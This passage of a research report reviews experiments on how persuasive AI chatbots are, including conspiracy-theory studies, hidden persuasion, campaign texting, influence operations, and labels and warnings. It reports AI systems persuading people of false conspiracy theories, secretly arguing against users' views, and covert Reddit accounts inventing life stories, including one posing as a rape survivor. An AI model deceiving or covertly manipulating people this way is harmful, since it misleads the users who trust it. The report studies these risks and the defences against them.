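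Chen and colleagues also had an AI rate 4,790 of the conversations. Those with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others, while those that urged the listener to do something, such as call a state representative, were the most persuasive. A chatbot may, however, suggest a phone call because the person has already been persuaded. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with a simple rule that more facts persuade more people. The number of claims is a good explanation for AI's lead over the debaters, but it may not explain why one model persuades better than another.

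The same experiments compared AI chats with real campaign advertising. On immigration, a chat raised support by 20 points and a video by 14. But the video lasted a minute at most and the median chat took seven turns, so some of the difference may come from the time people spent on the subject.

People may also resist an AI less than they would a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants debated matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were chatting with an AI and others with a person, but an AI wrote all the replies. Those who thought they faced an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Participants in pilot studies had said that an AI has no real opinions, or has fixed ones, so people may see little point in trying to change its mind.

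Arguing back is a defense at the point of acceptance, and people in these experiments argued back less because they knew, or thought they knew, that they were talking to a machine. This weakens the suggestion that labeling AI text might restore some lost protection. The effect may depend on the subject. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports an experiment with 955 people on conspiracy theories. According to Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, belief fell in that experiment whether participants took their partner for an AI or a person. The listener's willingness to argue may matter less there because evidence can settle more about a conspiracy theory than about the best time to exercise. An announced label also can't explain why AI beat the debaters, because the researchers never told participants which partners were AIs.

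### Whether people act, and how long the effect lasts

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations instead of opinions. They gave each participant a £1 bonus, and after the chat the participant could donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7 pence compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and talking to the AI raised it by 21 pence.

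In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organization Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that these sums are fractions of a pound and may reveal little about real donations. The objection is fair, especially since the participants were giving away money they had just received. Linch guesses that AI's overall persuasive ability lies between that of an average person and that of an average professional, mainly because AI persuasion seems to have had little effect outside the laboratory. But even a very capable persuader would have little effect if most people declined to talk to it, so the lack of effect may reflect how little attention people give AI persuaders more than how well those persuaders perform.

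Signing a petition is an action that takes similarly little effort. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which AI models promoted eight real British petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, to 14,779 people. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Chatting with the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

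The chats that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The second experiment compared eight strategies. Arguing with facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16 points. Letting the AI combine all the techniques raised it by 24. The effects on opinion and on signing had no detectable correlation across these strategies, or across 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment. But with so few data points and such similar effects on signing, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate correlation. The comparison also uses averages, so people who changed their minds may still have been more likely to sign.

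Opinions moved mostly among people who did not already support a petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. The AI persuaded many of these supporters to act on a view they already held, which helps explain the pattern. Goetz's churchgoers also accept an idea without acting on it. A few minutes of conversation was enough to get many petition supporters to act, but they only had to fill in a form. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on an action that involves sacrifice or danger.

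Most of the change in opinion fades. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in the contest with human experts, five to ten months after their chats. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and the earlier chat made no detectable difference to how much they gave. A single conversation does not seem to produce lasting ideological control. The effect of talking to the same AI every day, as Barnes's users would, remains untested.

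### Conspiracy theories in both directions

Some effects have lasted longer. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then had GPT-4 Turbo argue against it with evidence that addressed their reasons for believing it. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. The study tested acceptance on a subject where many psychologists thought evidence was nearly useless.

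*Science*, which published the study, later issued an expression of concern. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers, and the researchers still report a reduction of about 20% that lasts two months. The main finding looks sound, since the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the results in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that researchers have since extended the method to theories that are still emerging.

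AI can also instill such beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then assigned an AI to argue for or against it. The standard version of GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. About nine in ten of the theories were false, so the false side sounded almost as convincing as the true one. This is the situation that calls for Alexander's epistemic learned helplessness.

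Very large changes in belief were a partial exception. In an experiment using a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, 16% of people changed their belief by at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. A change that large was therefore some evidence that the AI was right, though far from proof.

An AI's effect on belief also depends on what its makers and users tell it to do. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the increase in belief when it promoted the theories fell to 4.6 points, but it debunked them about as well as before. It still misled some people by selecting true facts and leaving out their context. Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points.

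The researchers corrected the AI's false claims at the end of each session, and participants then believed the theory less than they had at the start. This is encouraging, but it means nobody knows how long the new beliefs would have lasted without a correction.

The experiment with the newer models also came closest to measuring transmission. Before and after the chat, 1,272 participants wrote a social media post about their theory and estimated how likely they were to share it. When the AI had argued against the theory, the share who would post in its favor fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. Arguing for the theory had much less effect. Claude and Grok each increased favorable posting by about 9 points, which was only borderline significant, and Gemini's increase of 4 points could easily be due to chance.

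People who had come to believe a theory were still reluctant to repeat it in public, perhaps because spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation. They seem to have resisted spreading the theory more than they resisted believing it. But the posts were imaginary, and none of these experiments tracked whether people passed an AI's argument on to anyone else, so Kokotajlo's worry about a meme that replicates 10% faster remains untested.

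## How well AI persuades people who did not ask for it, and what protects them

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot can change the opinions of people who have not come for a debate. Kalla randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a certain economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the user's original view without disclosing that it was designed to. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

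Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread), and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. If a standard deviation were 30 points on a 0–100 scale, the effects would be about 1 and 11 points, and the larger would be close to what researchers find when they pay people to chat. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

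The effect may be small because people discussed the policy with the chatbot and resisted its arguments, or because they hardly discussed it at all. The average includes anyone who never brought up the policy, and 0.034 is about 9% of 0.36. The result would therefore be about the same if one user in eleven had a conversation as effective as the open one and the other ten never discussed the policy. In that case, users were protected more by what they usually talk to chatbots about than by any wariness. A chatbot that steered conversations towards its subject, or argued about something people ask about every day, might have a larger effect.

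Timing could also explain some of the gap. The open conversation came at the end, while an argument from the first week had almost two months to fade. Chance matters too, because the effect is so small. If the groups were about equal in size, the true effect of hidden persuasion could be as low as zero or as high as two to three times the estimate. Even the higher figure would be less than a third of the effect of one open conversation.

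An earlier experiment suggests that hidden political bias has more influence when politics is certain to come up. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), 299 Republicans and Democrats used a language model without knowing that it might have a liberal or conservative slant. They gave opinions on obscure political topics and divided up a budget. Those with a slanted model tended to move towards its side. Everyone had to consider the political questions, and few people have a settled view of an obscure topic. In Kalla's experiment, by contrast, participants could talk about whatever they liked, and the chatbot argued against a view they already held.

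People who consult an AI about something unfamiliar are more like the earlier participants. Barnes also expected an assistant bot to gain influence this way, over a period longer than eight weeks. Kalla's experiment is good evidence that covert persuasion isn't easy on one policy, but it doesn't test what happens after a user has relied on an AI for years or become fond of it.

### Elections and influence operations

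Campaigns have strong reasons to use any persuasion technology that works. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if AI were as persuasive outside the laboratory as inside it, the effects should be visible by now, and that they aren't.

Text messages are the closest real-world equivalent of the laboratory chats. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a growing number of campaigns used AI agents to text voters, working from approved material. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes one campaign, run by Ace Parsi, a Democrat in West Virginia who is "personally pretty against AI" but wanted voters to feel that someone was listening. The agents can hold thousands of conversations a day. They record what voters care about, and some also try to change their minds.

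Most people ignore political messages from AI. Tadepalli, citing CBS News, says one campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied. Between 10% and 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, much longer than a typical laboratory chat. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that in a Wisconsin court race, an AI assistant texted more than 1.1 million people whom the organizers had identified as undecided, and just over 10,000 answered. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) gives a higher reply rate, 5–10%, in a passage about a company that sells AI texting.

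The average effect of the texts depends heavily on how many people reply. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a chat with an AI moved opinions by about 13 points. If every reply led to an equally effective conversation, and the texts had no effect on people who didn't reply, the average effect across everyone texted would be 13 points multiplied by the share who replied.

| Reply rate | Average effect across all targets (points) |
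|---|---|
| 0.9% (Wisconsin court race) | 0.1 |
| 1.7% (campaign cited by Tadepalli) | 0.2 |
| 5–10% (NPR) | 0.65–1.3 |

These figures overstate the AI's effect. Some replies are probably requests to stop, some come from people who already support the candidate, and much of the effect of a single conversation fades within a month. However, a small average effect can still be worthwhile if the texts are cheap and the race is close. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares the cost of persuading voters by chatbot with the cost of ordinary campaigning. It accounts for both whether voters "receive" a message and whether they "accept" it, which correspond to attention and acceptance in this report.

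Voters may also hold the use of AI against a campaign. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to judge different kinds of campaign outreach. They report that people judged outreach less favorably when it was meant to persuade, and separately when it used AI. Experiments that require people to read or chat don't measure this reaction.

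Tadepalli's evidence from advertising is weaker than the evidence from texting. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in the midterms, and about 90% of that was Republican spending. Republicans lost badly, and polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli reasons that if the ads had worked, Republicans should have done better than their polls.

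This doesn't follow unless the effect was large and came late. Polls taken after people saw the ads would already count anyone the ads had won over. Polls also miss by several points for many other reasons, and a four-point miss is about 20 times the average effect calculated for the texting campaign with a 1.7% reply rate. Republicans might have lost by slightly more without the ads. An AI-generated ad is also often an ordinary ad with cheaper pictures, so using one is a different test from using a chatbot that answers each voter's objections. The results make it unlikely that AI gave one party a huge advantage, but a small advantage wouldn't be detectable in them.

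Foreign influence operations have also done poorly. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on groups in Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT to spread propaganda. Its first report rated five operations on the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure of how far a campaign spreads beyond the accounts that started it, and none scored above 2. Many of the operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

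But OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and the ones that behave most like real people are the hardest to catch. The first report also covers 2024 models, which were less persuasive than those that beat the debaters in 2026. It shows that producing propaganda cheaply does not create an audience for it, and finding an audience was probably the main obstacle for these groups.

Tadepalli's last example is a network of several hundred fake accounts that argued for letting Nvidia sell its chips to China. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, exposed the network, and Tadepalli doubts it changed anyone's mind. That may be right, but personal impressions can't settle the question, because people notice clumsy bots but don't know when a convincing one has persuaded them.

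Tadepalli attributes the gap between laboratory and real-world results mostly to attention. Participants in experiments volunteer to read long messages, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and treat the AI as a trustworthy source. A canvasser first has to get people to open the door. Simon had also warned, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (September 2026), that the ability to persuade may not turn into real influence. The reply rates support this explanation better than the election results do, because they directly measure how many people were willing to listen.

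### Covert accounts and chatbots that recruit

AI has done much better where people were already listening. On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite counterarguments, and publicly credit any comment that changes their mind. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes an experiment in which University of Zurich researchers secretly ran AI accounts there. The accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of users at changing minds.

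The people the AI argued with weren't paid and didn't know they were in an experiment, so the result can't be due to laboratory conditions. It also shows that an AI can take part in a human discussion without putting people off. But users of r/ChangeMyView ask for counterarguments, which removes the obstacle that made the texting campaigns fail. Crediting a comment is also a quick public gesture that may reflect only a small or temporary change of mind.

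Some of the accounts used invented personal histories, including one that claimed to be a rape survivor. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Readers on r/ChangeMyView could inspect the accounts' arguments but could not check the life stories that came with them. Part of the accounts' success may come from lies that many human users would not tell, though anyone willing to use AI dishonestly would still have that advantage.

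A chatbot that someone chooses to talk to has their attention without needing a disguise. Adele Lopez's LessWrong post *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes users who, after long conversations, came to regard their chatbot as a persona with a mind of its own and posted its writings on Reddit and elsewhere. Some of the texts argued for AI rights, and others were prompts for bringing out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. If Lopez's interpretation is right, these users listened, believed, acted and passed the idea on, so their defenses failed at all four points.

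Anyone can read the posts, so they are good evidence that this happens. It is hard to estimate from them how often it happens, because Lopez went looking for such cases and had no count of the users who talked to chatbots just as much without doing anything similar. The posts also don't establish that the chatbot was the cause, since some users may have already been interested in mysticism or may have been playing a role. Calling the personas "parasitic" assumes that they gained at the users' expense. Lopez's examples also can't show whether the personas attract new users fast enough to keep spreading.

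### Labels and warnings

Telling people that they are dealing with an AI, the most obvious protection, seems to do little on its own. Gallegos and colleagues stated their finding in the title of a 2025 paper, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. Tomaino's participants even argued back less when they believed their partner was an AI.

Labeling a message as AI-written may even weaken people's resistance to sharing it. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people read a message from the other side of a political argument. When they thought an AI had written it, they were more open to it, more willing to share it and more interested in learning about the counterarguments. They also felt less hostile towards the other side. This may help reduce polarization,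 as the researchers suggest, but a propagandist could exploit the same openness.

Telling people what the AI is trying to do appears to work better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a British experiment from July 2026 in which telling people that a chatbot was trying to persuade them made it less persuasive. The researchers recruited enough people to have about a 98% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), some participants read a short general warning before an AI tried to change their views over at least three exchanges. One of the paper's studies also told some of them the AI's specific motives. The warning gave some protection, as the title indicates.

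But a similar disclosure made no detectable difference in *Just the Facts* (2026), which tested why AI can talk people out of conspiracy theories. Participants who knew that the AI would try to persuade them still lowered their belief by about 9 points. The data were about 6.5 times more likely if the disclosure had no effect than if it had one. Telling the AI to keep its replies as short as possible, which roughly halved their length, also made no clear difference. The only change that made a clear difference was telling the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments.

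These results are compatible if a warning makes people discount what an AI merely asserts, but not evidence they find convincing. That would be close to ideal if people could tell good evidence from bad, but Costello and colleagues found that AI could argue for conspiracy theories almost as effectively as against them. A useful warning would have to weaken false cases more than true ones. *Just the Facts* doesn't show whether a disclosure does this, because it tested one only on an AI that was arguing against conspiracy theories.

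A warning can also make people less likely to give up a mistaken belief. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had ChatGPT try to talk 2,144 Americans out of an economic misconception they held. Some first read a short message saying that the AI was biased against their party. The message reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%, with an uncertainty range of 16% to 40%. It may have given people a reason to argue back, which Tomaino's participants lacked.

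Any politician can accuse any AI of bias, whether or not the accusation is true. If a warning makes both true and false claims 28% less convincing, people end up believing fewer of both and are no better at telling them apart. This is a milder form of epistemic learned helplessness, with the same drawback. The protection is also partial, since a 28% cut would still leave about 9 points of a 13-point effect.

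### Inoculation

Labels and warnings help only if someone discloses that an AI is involved. Nobody told the users in Kalla's experiment or on r/ChangeMyView. Inoculation prepares people in advance, so it could in principle protect them from an AI they don't recognize as one.

The social psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in the early 1960s. He chose beliefs that people had never heard anyone dispute, such as that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal. Some participants read arguments for the belief, while others read a weak argument against it and a refutation of that argument. When both groups later faced a strong attack on the belief, the second group held on to it better. The exposure warns people that their belief is open to attack and gives them practice at defending it, much as a vaccine prepares the body with a harmless form of a germ.

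The philosopher Andy Norman claims in *Mental Immunity* (2021) that minds literally have immune systems. This is reasonable if an immune system is anything whose function is to keep out what harms its owner, since people do check what they hear and reject some of it. But many of the defenses in this report have no such function. The voters who ignored an AI's texts were probably busy or annoyed, and Goetz's critic made the same point about inferences that people never draw. Inoculation can work even if the mind has no dedicated system for rejecting bad ideas, so its success would not show that Norman is right.

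Researchers have started using AI to deliver inoculation. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) had AI write material that warned American voters about false election rumors, presented as either an article or a chatbot conversation. They surveyed 5,432 registered voters shortly before the 2024 election and 4,385 shortly after it. Nobody appears to have published a trial of whether full inoculation, with a weakened argument and a refutation, protects people from a chatbot that then tries to persuade them.

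Such a trial would face a difficulty that McGuire's did not, because a chatbot can answer each person's objections with arguments that person has never heard, and nobody can prepare refutations for all of them. Many modern programs avoid this problem by teaching people to recognize manipulative techniques, such as scapegoating or emotional language. But an AI that persuades by supplying many relevant factual claims, some of them false, may use none of those techniques. People would have to check the claims, and a chatbot can produce them much faster than anyone can check them.
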